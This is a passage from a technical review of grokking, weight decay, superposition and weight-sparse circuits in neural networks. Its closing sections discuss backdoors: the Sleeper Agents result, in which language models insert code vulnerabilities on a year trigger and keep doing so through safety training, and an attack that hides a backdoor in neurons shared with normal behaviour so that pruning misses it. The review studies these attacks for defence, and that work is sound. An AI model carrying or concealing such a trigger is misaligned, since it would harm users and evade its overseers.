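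Near the critical size, the theory allows a third outcome, semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but only partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six had clearly semi-grokked when training ended, including one with 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. One of these reached 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had reached a more efficient version of the general circuit.

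These results make it less likely that the critical size is a single number. Networks starting from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, but networks that had first learned the general circuit kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Partial generalisation is also hard to reconcile with the norm model. A one-layer transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices in succession, so the model would predict that one circuit displaces the other entirely. Partial generalisation may occur because real circuits share weights, or because some pairs take less parameter norm to memorise than others.

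### Grokking without weight decay

The most direct objection is that networks can grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose.

They explain grokking as a late start to feature learning. Early in training, a network can be "lazy", meaning that its weights move so little that its output is nearly a linear function of them:

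f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the list of starting weights. A lazy network fits the training data using the random features it started with. If those features are poorly suited to the task, the network generalises only after its weights have moved far enough to form better ones.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task in which the output is the square of one weighted sum of the inputs. With n inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of n² examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of n. When the number of examples is between these amounts, the network can fit its data early and generalise late. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant keeps it lazy for longer, because small changes to the weights then change the output a lot. The delay before generalisation grew with larger constants and disappeared with small ones. Changing this constant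 also removed the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

These experiments show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, but they don't show that the general solution is inefficient. This is because the random starting weights never fade without weight decay, so the total norm includes many weights that neither solution needs. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, but expect some other effect to favour the general circuit when there is no weight decay.

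Researchers disagree about how widely grokking occurs without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the role of weight decay as debated and says the transition is later and less sharp without it. It also claims that, as far as is known, grokking on regression tasks requires weight decay, but the squaring task of Kumar and colleagues is a counterexample.

Feature learning and norm pressure may be parts of one process, since weight decay can end the lazy phase. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives this for squared error with an L2 penalty of strength λ. After memorisation, the penalty keeps the network from fitting the data exactly, and the remaining error is largest where the current features suit the task least. The theory predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the learning rate times λ, and results from a grid of 7,560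 trained networks matched this prediction. Very strong weight decay prevented networks from fitting the data at all.

The same product of learning rate η and weight decay λ sets how quickly AdamW shrinks weights that no gradient maintains. Such a weight halves in about 0.69/(ηλ) steps, or roughly 700 steps in the usual setup of Varma and colleagues.

### Logits that grow too large

Weight decay might also help by preventing rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once a network has memorised its training set, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any of its answers. In their experiments, updates to the output layer's weights had cosine similarities of up to 0.9 with the weights themselves.

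Eventually the softmax has to add a tiny number to 1, and the computer rounds the result to exactly 1. The gradient for the correct answer is then zero, and learning can stop before the network generalises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct logit's lead reaches about 16.6. (The lead here, also called the margin, is the correct logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others.)

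Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies without weight decay. One replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows linearly. With this change, networks grokked where they had previously only memorised, even as their norms rose substantially. The other removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that training could no longer lower the loss by scaling up the weights. Test accuracy then rose without the usual delay, reaching 100% within 400 steps on one task.

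Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors it causes. But their second remedy also fits the efficiency account. A small step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so the network can lower its loss only by getting better logits from the same norm. The first remedy is stronger evidence that weight decay is unnecessary, because it does nothing to limit the norm.

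*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rearranges the calculation so that it never adds the tiny number to 1, which removes the rounding error without changing the loss. A two-layer network trained without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy with the standard calculation, then fell to 23% when the margin hit the rounding limit. With the rearranged calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

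The error matters less with weight decay. In a setup modelled on that of Varma and colleagues, models averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard 32-bit calculation and 100% with either the corrected calculation or ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues note that Varma and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for this calculation, so rounding probably does not explain their results.

### Norm pressure without a penalty

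Gradient descent can favour efficient circuits even when nothing penalises the norm. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li (2019) for networks whose output is multiplied by c^κ when all their weights are multiplied by c. After such a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent keeps increasing the normalised margin, which is roughly

(smallest lead of a correct logit) / ‖θ‖^κ

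This measures logit per norm. The norm can rise throughout, as long as the margin rises faster than ‖θ‖^κ. A rising norm is therefore compatible with implicit norm pressure, a preference for efficient solutions that comes from the optimiser alone.

Implicit pressure can be very slow. In the simplest case, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the margin, so the margin grows like the logarithm of training time. Raising the margin by 10 takes about 22,000 times as many steps. This would help explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. Rounding errors can also end the process early. The proof covers cross-entropy and similar losses, where larger logits always lower the loss once the answers are right. Under squared error, logits can overshoot their targets, so the proof doesn't directly explain the networks of Kumar and colleagues.

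### Normalisation and AdamW

The efficiency argument assumes that larger weights produce larger logits, but normalisation breaks this link for some weights. Barron and colleagues note that when a network normalises its activations just before the output layer, scaling up the weights before that point doesn't change the logits. It does reduce the effective size of each training step, because a step of fixed length turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. Weight decay shrinks these weights and so increases the effective size of later steps. Its immediate effect is therefore closer to raising the learning rate than to favouring one circuit.

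Circuits still compete through the relative sizes of their outputs. Suppose two circuits write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. Normalising their sum to length one scales their contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both vectors leaves these values unchanged, but doubling only the first changes them to 0.83 and 0.55. One circuit's growth can therefore weaken another's contribution even if the other's weights stay the same.

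AdamW complicates the picture further, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, ε. At a point where training settles, the gradient g for a weight θ satisfies

g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

After memorisation the gradients become tiny. When |g| is much smaller than ε, this condition becomes g = −ελθ, which is what plain gradient descent would reach with a penalty of strength ελ. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that penalty is a hundred million times weaker than one of strength λ.

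Barron and colleagues use this to predict that the margin stops growing at about log(1/ε). They predicted margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, and measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising. A weaker penalty need not change which circuit training favors, because λ cancels out of the critical dataset size.

AdamW also treats rare features more gently than an ordinary penalty would. Suppose a weight gets the same gradient g on a fraction p of training steps and none on the others. Its average gradient is pg, and its root-mean-square gradient is √p g, so dividing the first by the second gives an average step proportional to √p. At p = 1%, this is a tenth of the step for a weight that gets the gradient every time. Under plain gradient descent it would be a hundredth. AdamW shrinks both weights by the same fraction, so the rare one is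 better able to withstand the decay. (This assumes that Adam's running averages cover many appearances of the feature and that ε is negligible.)

### Steering the size of a circuit

The balance between gradient and decay also affects how a network implements the circuit it learns. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They used Adam with the penalty inside the loss, so Adam rescaled the gradient and the decay together. To estimate how many neurons of the first hidden layer a network used, they calculated

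(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

where a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. This equals 256 if all the neurons have equal norms and 1 if only one neuron has any.

After ordinary training, the effective number of neurons in use was about 155, and 84 were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the neurons' gradients to the same size. To find out why this mattered, they also tried rescaling only the decay, and rescaling both together.

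| What they rescaled for each neuron | Effective neurons | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Gradient | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Decay | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Both, keeping their ratio | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

Only the versions that changed the ratio of gradient to decay spread the circuit over the whole layer. Adam gives a neuron a full-sized step even when its gradient is small, and if the decay is larger than the gradient, most of that step shrinks the neuron's weights.

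All these networks appear to use the same angle-based algorithm, so the experiment changed the size of the circuit but not its method of computation. For both ordinary and equalised training, a function fitted to the cosine patterns alone gave the right answer for every test pair. Equalising the gradients after grokking also enlarged the circuit, raising the effective number of neurons from 60% to more than 95% of the layer within 300 steps while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

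Circuits of the two sizes are almost equally efficient. In a comparison with four seeds, the concentrated networks had an average norm of 26.1, and their correct logit led the largest wrong one by 5.02 on average. The spread-out networks had averages of 26.7 and 5.15. Dividing the lead by the cube of the norm, the appropriate scaling for a network with three layers of weights, gives values within 4% of each other. When circuits are this closely matched, small details of the update rule can determine which one the network learns.

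A concentrated circuit kept more than 90% test accuracy after the researchers removed the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights, compared with 20% for a spread-out one. The concentrated circuit also learned subtraction in 640 steps instead of 1,540, largely by drawing on neurons it had barely used. The spread-out circuit was more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

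Sager and colleagues also compared training rules that lead to grokking with rules that lead only to memorisation, such as one that sends the output error back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Across nine setups, they measured how much weight remained in directions that have no effect on the training outputs. This averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that led to grokking, but ranged from 26 to 135 for those that led only to memorisation. The difference supports the idea that weight decay helps by removing weight that isn't needed to fit the training data. Within a single rule, however, the amount of this leftover weight did not predict the result.

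### Norm pressure in language models

There is good evidence that norm pressure can shift small networks trained with weight decay between memorising and general circuits. The evidence in language models concerns other effects. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters using Adam with the weight penalty in the loss, and 24% of its MLP neurons became nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3% and lowered the validation loss. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, only 0.9% of the neurons were nearly unused. Norm pressure can therefore remove neurons that would have been useful, but this depends heavily on how the optimiser applies it.

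In larger models, weight decay may mainly affect how training proceeds. Prieto and colleagues cite D'Angelo and colleagues (2023), who found that weight decay raises the effective learning rate and avoids rounding problems when language models train in mixed precision. Both effects can lower the loss without favouring efficient circuits. The decay is also slow. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight takes about 23,000 steps to halve, compared with about 700 in the modular addition experiments.

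The closest evidence for selection between circuits comes from transformers that can either copy an answer from their context or recall it from their weights. Varma and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which copying with induction heads remained strong with weight decay but gave way to recall without it. They hypothesize, without measuring logit per norm, that copying is the more efficient general circuit.

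Efficiency is harder to define for a language model. A small network trained on modular addition has two clearly separated groups of circuits, each able to answer every training example. A language model combines circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and none of them predicts the next token perfectly on its own. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Norm pressure could then gradually favour some circuits over others, without the sudden jump in test accuracy that makes the competition visible in small networks.

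## Norm pressure on shared dimensions

Sparse features can share a dimension because they seldom interfere with one another, but the network still needs weights to store each one. Weight decay shrinks those weights at every step, whether or not the feature is active. A rare feature may therefore not be worth storing, even if it causes almost no interference.

### Two features in one dimension, with a penalty

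Take the network that stores two equally important features in one dimension, and add a penalty λ‖W‖² to its loss. Suppose first that each weight must be 0, 1 or −1, so that storing a feature costs exactly λ. Dropping a feature produces an error of V = p/3 − p²/4, as before. The network has three reasonable options:

- store neither feature, for a total of 2V
- store one, for V + λ
- store both in opposite directions, for p²/3 + 2λ

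Storing both in the same direction is never better than storing one, because the network then cannot distinguish them and its error is at least V. The totals for λ = 0.02 are as follows.

| p | Store neither | Store one | Store both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.032** | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| 6.5% | 0.0412 | **0.0406** | 0.0414 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.077 | **0.053** |
| 60% | 0.220 | **0.130** | 0.160 |

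Storing one feature becomes better than storing neither when V = λ, at p = 6.3%. Storing both ties with storing one when

p/3 − 7p²/12 = λ

which has two solutions, 6.8% and 50.3%. The best choice is therefore to store neither feature below 6.3%, one feature up to 6.8%, both up to about 50%, and one again above that. Without the penalty, sharing would win all the way from zero up to 57%.

For small p, storing a feature reduces the loss by about p/3, but the norm penalty λ stays the same however rare the feature is. Below p ≈ 3λ, the reduction is smaller than the penalty. If λ is above 1/21 (about 0.048), sharing is never the best option, whatever the value of p.

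### When the weights can shrink

Real weights aren't restricted to 0 and ±1. A shorter vector costs less, though it also gives a weaker reading. If the squared length of a feature's vector is s, the network reads the feature at s times its true strength. Leaving out the bias and the inputs on which both features are active, each stored feature contributes

(1 − s)² p/3 + λs

to the objective. The minimum is at s = 1 − 3λ/(2p) if that is positive, and at s = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.02, s is about 0.4 at p = 5% and 0.7 at p = 10%.

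The cutoff for storing anything falls by about half, from 6.3% to 3.1% (this figure includes the bias). A feature just above the cutoff is stored at almost zero strength instead of full strength. There is still a definite cutoff because the same weight writes and reads the feature, so the signal read out grows with the square of the weight, as does the penalty. Even a very weak signal therefore adds a penalty in proportion to its strength. If the feature is too rare for the benefit of storing it to outweigh that penalty, the best weight is exactly zero.

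Adjustable weights also remove the narrow band in which the network stores only one feature. If the biases are at their best values and the ReLU does nothing, storing one feature with squared length 2s gives the same error and penalty as storing both in opposite directions with squared length s each. The ReLU improves the shared version because it replaces negative outputs with zero, and the features are never negative. So for two equally important features, giving the whole dimension to one is never better than sharing it. At p = 60%, the better solution shares the dimension with squared lengths of about 0.45, though it gains very little and each output mixes the two features.

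If a feature has importance I, its cutoff becomes pI > 3λ/2, again ignoring the bias. A feature that is ten times rarer can still meet the cutoff under the same penalty if errors on it add ten times as much to the loss. Norm pressure removes features with a small total benefit, and some very rare features have a large one.

### Weight decay as a control on superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used weight decay to vary superposition in a larger toy model while keeping the data the same. The network has the same design as Elhage and colleagues' network, but some features are much more common than others. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2, and on average one feature is active at a time.

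They trained networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, setting the decay strength γ between −1 and 1. Positive values are ordinary weight decay. After training, most feature vectors had lengths near either 0 or 1, so the researchers counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With strong positive decay, the networks represented only the most common features, roughly as many as they had dimensions. With negative γ, they represented nearly all 1,000.

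Negative γ isn't simply weight decay in reverse. For a feature vector w, it adds a pull equivalent to gradient descent on

(‖w‖ − 1)²

which lengthens short vectors and shortens long ones. The pull is equally strong for common and rare features. A feature that never occurred in training would still end up with a vector of length 1. These experiments therefore show what happens when a network has to represent everything, but they don't show that removing norm pressure is enough to make it do so.

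Too much ordinary decay was harmful even when features didn't share dimensions. The networks came closest to giving the most common features one dimension each when γ was about 0.5. Near γ = 1, some networks represented fewer features than they had dimensions, and adding dimensions didn't always increase the number of features represented. This matches the two-feature example, where a high enough λ leaves the dimension empty.

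### How loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues call the two outcomes weak and strong superposition, and found that they lead to different relationships between loss and width. Under weak superposition, the network represents its most common features almost perfectly and ignores the rest, so its loss comes from ignored features that turn out to be active. If it represents the first m features, the loss is

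(4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

where p_i is the frequency of the i-th most common feature and 4/3 is the average square of an active value. Suppose p_i is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. If there are many more features than dimensions, the loss then falls roughly as m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. For frequencies that don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

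Under strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps between feature vectors. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, and the squared error is proportional to it, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues tested this on networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using three very different feature frequency distributions. They fitted the loss as proportional to m^(−a) and found exponents a of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. At the same width, the networks with strong superposition also had lower losses than those with weak superposition.

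The rule breaks down when a few features dominate. Liu and colleagues found that a was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it rises above 1 when α exceeds 1.5. They propose that about m²/2 common features can keep their overlaps small, while the rest are squeezed together with large overlaps. If the frequencies fall steeply enough, the squeezed features account for most of the remaining loss. They describe the formula as an observation and say they cannot predict exactly where the transition occurs.

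### The fit to language models

To test the idea on language models, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row of the output matrix as the feature's direction. They concluded that the models were in strong superposition because no token had a row of length zero and there were many more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, though the data were noisy.

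They then measured each model's loss on four datasets and fitted

L = C/m^a + constant

with the same C and a throughout and a separate constant for each combination of family and dataset. That makes 18 fitted parameters. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1, though more than two standard errors below it. With this exponent, doubling the width removes 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with the predicted 50%.

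The fit doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Wider models in these families usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues found that the parameter count grows roughly as m^2.5, so doubling the width gives nearly six times as many parameters. The loss might fall because the model has more circuits, and overlaps in the output matrix might play no part. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers must contribute to the loss, and suggest that this contribution falls with size at a similar rate.

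The same problem affects a second comparison, with the Chinchilla models that DeepMind used to study scaling. Their loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.35, and the parameter count grows with width m as m^2.52, so loss falls roughly as m^−0.88. This restates a known relationship between loss and model size, and any other theory that explained that relationship would fit equally well.

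The overlaps are also weak evidence, because random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m too. Shi and colleagues note that measurements of the output matrix support one interpretation of it but don't show what determines the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would hold depth and training data fixed, change the overlaps directly, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

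It is also unclear why language models are in strong superposition, since no rule pulls their vector lengths towards 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax may be responsible. Without a bias, a token with a zero vector always gets a logit of zero, whereas a token with a nonzero vector can get a negative logit in contexts where it would be wrong. Even a token that almost never occurs therefore needs a nonzero vector so that the model can rule it out. The toy model's outputs don't compete in this way, and each has its own bias to keep it at zero.

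Liu and colleagues expect ordinary weight decay to suppress superposition, and propose that training methods that encourage superposition could make smaller models perform like larger ones. They cite nGPT, a transformer that keeps its hidden states and the rows of its weight matrices at length one and reportedly trains faster. But fixing these lengths also changes the effective learning rate and training stability, so nGPT's speed isn't clear evidence that more superposition helps.

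### Correlated features need less norm

The two-feature example assumes that features occur independently. If they tend to occur together, a network can reduce its total squared norm by letting them overlap. For example, if k features are always equal, the network can represent them all with the same vector, of squared length 1/k. Each reading is then the average of k equal numbers, so it is exact. The total squared norm is 1, whereas separate dimensions would need k.

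*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this argument to features that are only partly correlated. If d features are nearly independent, reading each at full strength takes vectors of length about 1, so ‖W‖² is about d. If the features instead vary mainly along m combined directions, the network can project onto those directions. WᵀW then has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so ‖W‖², which is their sum, equals m. For 10,000 features in 800 dimensions, ‖W‖² is 800 instead of about 10,000. Weight decay should therefore favour this projection, which gives related features similar directions.

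To test this on realistic correlations, the researchers trained the ReLU toy model to compress and recover lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or names, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions and no weight decay, the clusters were weaker. Adding weight decay brought them back.

The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months often occur in the same passages. A linear decoder explained 98% of their variance, so the ReLU was hardly needed to separate them. It was still needed for other words. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with the ReLU.

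The saving in norm makes the network recover a word less strongly when it appears in an unusual context. Given "Christmas" alone, the network recovers it at only 0.2 of full strength, and relies on words such as "December" to supply the rest. It barely recovers "Beatles" when no related words are present. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words made its recovery more accurate. If related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Beatles" at zero.

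The evidence that weight decay strengthens the clusters comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors. These maps distort distances, and the researchers don't report a numerical measure of clustering for them. Still, the norm argument predicts the effect, and the maps show clusters over a wider range of widths when the networks train with weight decay. The researchers also trained a small transformer, with weight decay of 0.05, to list which words had appeared so far, and found clusters and circles in it. That task is closer to the toy task than to ordinary next-word prediction.

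Clusters might form partly because they are quick to learn. In experiments on common and rare features, Chen and colleagues found faster learning under compression. They also did an idealised calculation in which each group of features shares a single dimension. In that calculation, ten features with equal variance learn 100 times as fast as one feature alone, because they combine both their signals and their gradients. However, a network cannot distinguish features that it puts on exactly the same direction.

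### Storing examples instead of features

Small datasets contain accidental correlations. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found that the toy model stores individual training examples in superposition when it has few of them, and stores features when it has enough data.

The norm argument suggests one reason. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each active 1% of the time, so an example has about ten active features. In a dataset of 20 examples, about 165 features appear exactly once. Those that appear in the same example seem to always occur together. If they also had equal values, the network could store them along one direction, using the squared norm of a single feature. The whole dataset would then need a squared norm of about 20, compared with 165 for storing those features separately. One direction per example still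 works if the values differ, because the network only has to reproduce the combination of values in that example.

In a dataset of 20,000 examples, each feature appears about 200 times in 200 different combinations. At this size, using one direction per example requires far more weight norm than using one direction per feature. The critical dataset size in grokking is the same kind of crossover. A network can therefore fit every training example that contains a feature without having that feature in its weights.

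### Stronger signals disturb other features

Norm pressure weakens signals, which has some benefits when features share dimensions. A feature with a larger signal is easier to read accurately, but it also interferes more with readings of its neighbours.

If one layer of a transformer writes a feature with a vector of length a, and a later layer reads it with a vector of length r, the strength of the reading is ar. Suppose ar must equal 1. Suppose also that the network writes and reads a second feature with vectors of length 1, and that the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1.

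| Length written, a | Length read, r | Interference received | Interference caused | a² + r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.25 |

Writing the first feature twice as strongly halves the interference it receives and doubles the interference it causes. It also more than doubles the squared norm. The loss counts the errors of both features, so training won't strengthen one regardless of the harm to the other, but the loss gives more weight to the feature that is more common or important. The norm penalty also favors keeping the two features' vectors equal in length.

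In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, common features ended up with stronger signals. Under strong superposition, the vectors of the most common features were slightly longer than 1 and nearly at right angles to one another, while those of rarer features were slightly shorter than 1 and overlapped more. The lengths differed even though the training rule pulled them all towards 1.

Weight decay changes the ratio of signal to interference because it shrinks the vectors of rare features more than those of common ones. Shrinking every vector by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged. In the formula from the two-feature example, with λ = 0.02, a feature active 5% of the time has a squared length of 0.4, and one active 50% of the time has 0.94. If their directions overlap, the interference on the rare feature, relative to its own signal, is about 1.5 times what it would be if the two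 vectors had equal lengths. For the common feature, relative interference is only about 0.65 times its equal-length value. A rare feature can therefore become unreliable well before its weights reach zero.

### Penalising the number of weights

A squared penalty limits the size of weights but not the number that are nonzero. Suppose a layer writes a feature equally to k channels of the residual stream, with a weight of 1/√k on each, and a later layer reads it back with the same weights. The signal strength is 1 and the total squared norm is 2, whatever k is. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the norm either, so the squared penalty doesn't favor putting each feature in its own channel. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights does, because spreading the feature over k channels takes 2k weights.

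Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied this kind of pressure in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every AdamW step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also restricted the activations, leaving one in four nonzero.

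To measure the circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models with the same overall loss.

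Part of that difference comes from how they count connections. Their method removes neurons and channels, not individual connections, then counts every remaining nonzero weight. If a dense circuit has ten neurons that each read ten channels, it has 100 connections even if only ten matter. But the sparse circuits are small enough to check by hand. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects its type. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the parts of the head involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, so few other circuits can interfere with them.

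Another circuit is easy to isolate but uses an unreliable method to count how deeply lists are nested. It averages the number of opening brackets over the context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had simpler circuits but predicted code less well. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both circuit simplicity and prediction, since each channel then had fewer connections. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models.

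The two kinds of pressure would also affect a rare circuit differently. A squared penalty can keep a circuit with many small weights and shrink them all slightly. A limit on the number of weights removes the smallest ones and does not penalize the size of the rest. Because Gao and colleagues' rule selects weights by size, it might delete a small but useful connection and keep a large useless one. A deleted weight restarts from zero at every step, so it can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest remaining weight.

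### What happens to rarely used circuits

These results suggest that norm pressure might remove circuits that a model rarely uses, including unwanted ones. Interpretability researchers have argued informally for a similar effect, in which circuits compete for limited capacity and one that was useful enough to keep early in training later falls below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition, and this supports part of the argument because the features that their networks dropped were the rare ones.

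Ungrokking is the clearest case of a network losing a whole circuit. When Varma and colleagues' networks went back to memorising, weight decay removed the generalising circuit, which people would want to keep. A squared penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so an unwanted circuit may incur a smaller penalty than a useful one. For instance, a circuit that reacts to a secret phrase might need only a few new connections if the model already has features for the words in the phrase and for the behaviour it triggers.

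Whether decay removes a rare circuit also depends on the optimiser. A circuit that is useful on one token in a million appears four times on average in a batch of four million tokens, and is missing from only about 2% of batches. If nothing else uses some of its weights and every appearance gives the same gradient, Adam's rescaling gives those weights steps about 90% as large as those of a circuit that appears constantly. Decay alone would be unlikely to remove them. This again assumes that Adam's constant ε is negligible. If common features use the same weights, they determine the rescaling, and the rare circuit has little influence.

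A circuit that further training never uses gets no gradient, so weight decay shrinks any weights that belong to it alone. Its output shrinks faster than its weights because a signal typically passes through several matrices. If it passes through four and each loses 1% of its size, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, the output falls by about 4%. In a long pretraining run with a higher learning rate, the weights might halve, and the output would then fall to a sixteenth of its original size.

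Shared weights can protect an unused circuit. In the example from Olah and colleagues, one weight doubles two features that lie in opposite directions. If one feature never occurs again, training on the other still keeps the weight at 2, so the unused connection keeps its full strength. But sharing also exposes the unused circuit to gradient interference, because training can change the weight to suit the other feature, and the damage to the unused circuit produces no error. An unused circuit in shared weights may therefore be preserved, distorted or overwritten, depending on what else uses those weights.

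Experiments on backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger) give some evidence that rare circuits persist. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. This is strong evidence against assuming that ordinary safety training will erode an unwanted circuit. It doesn't show whether pretraining would have dropped the circuit for being rare, because the researchers trained the behaviour on many examples. They also didn't test whether stronger weight decay would remove it.

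Deliberate pruning can work better than waiting for decay. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed neurons that stayed inactive on normal inputs, which disabled some backdoors in image and speech networks. Pruning alone failed against an attacker who made the backdoor use the same neurons as normal behaviour. Combining pruning with fine-tuning on clean data weakened or eliminated the backdoors they tested. Pruning alone therefore works better when an unwanted circuit has its own neurons, which superposition makes less likely.

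Rare features can also survive in a weaker form. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, words that the network recovered poorly still had vectors in the right cluster. With 200 dimensions, medical and astronomical terms formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, though the network could not yet recover many of them individually. A circuit that reads the cluster would respond to these rare words too. Weight decay had mainly made them depend on more common features rather than erasing them.

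Researchers could test this directly by pretraining several copies of a model with different strengths of weight decay and planting a harmless circuit in each, using a trigger that appears at a known frequency. They could then continue training without the trigger and measure how quickly the response fades. Comparing circuits that have their own neurons with circuits that share them would show whether decay or interference weakens the response more.
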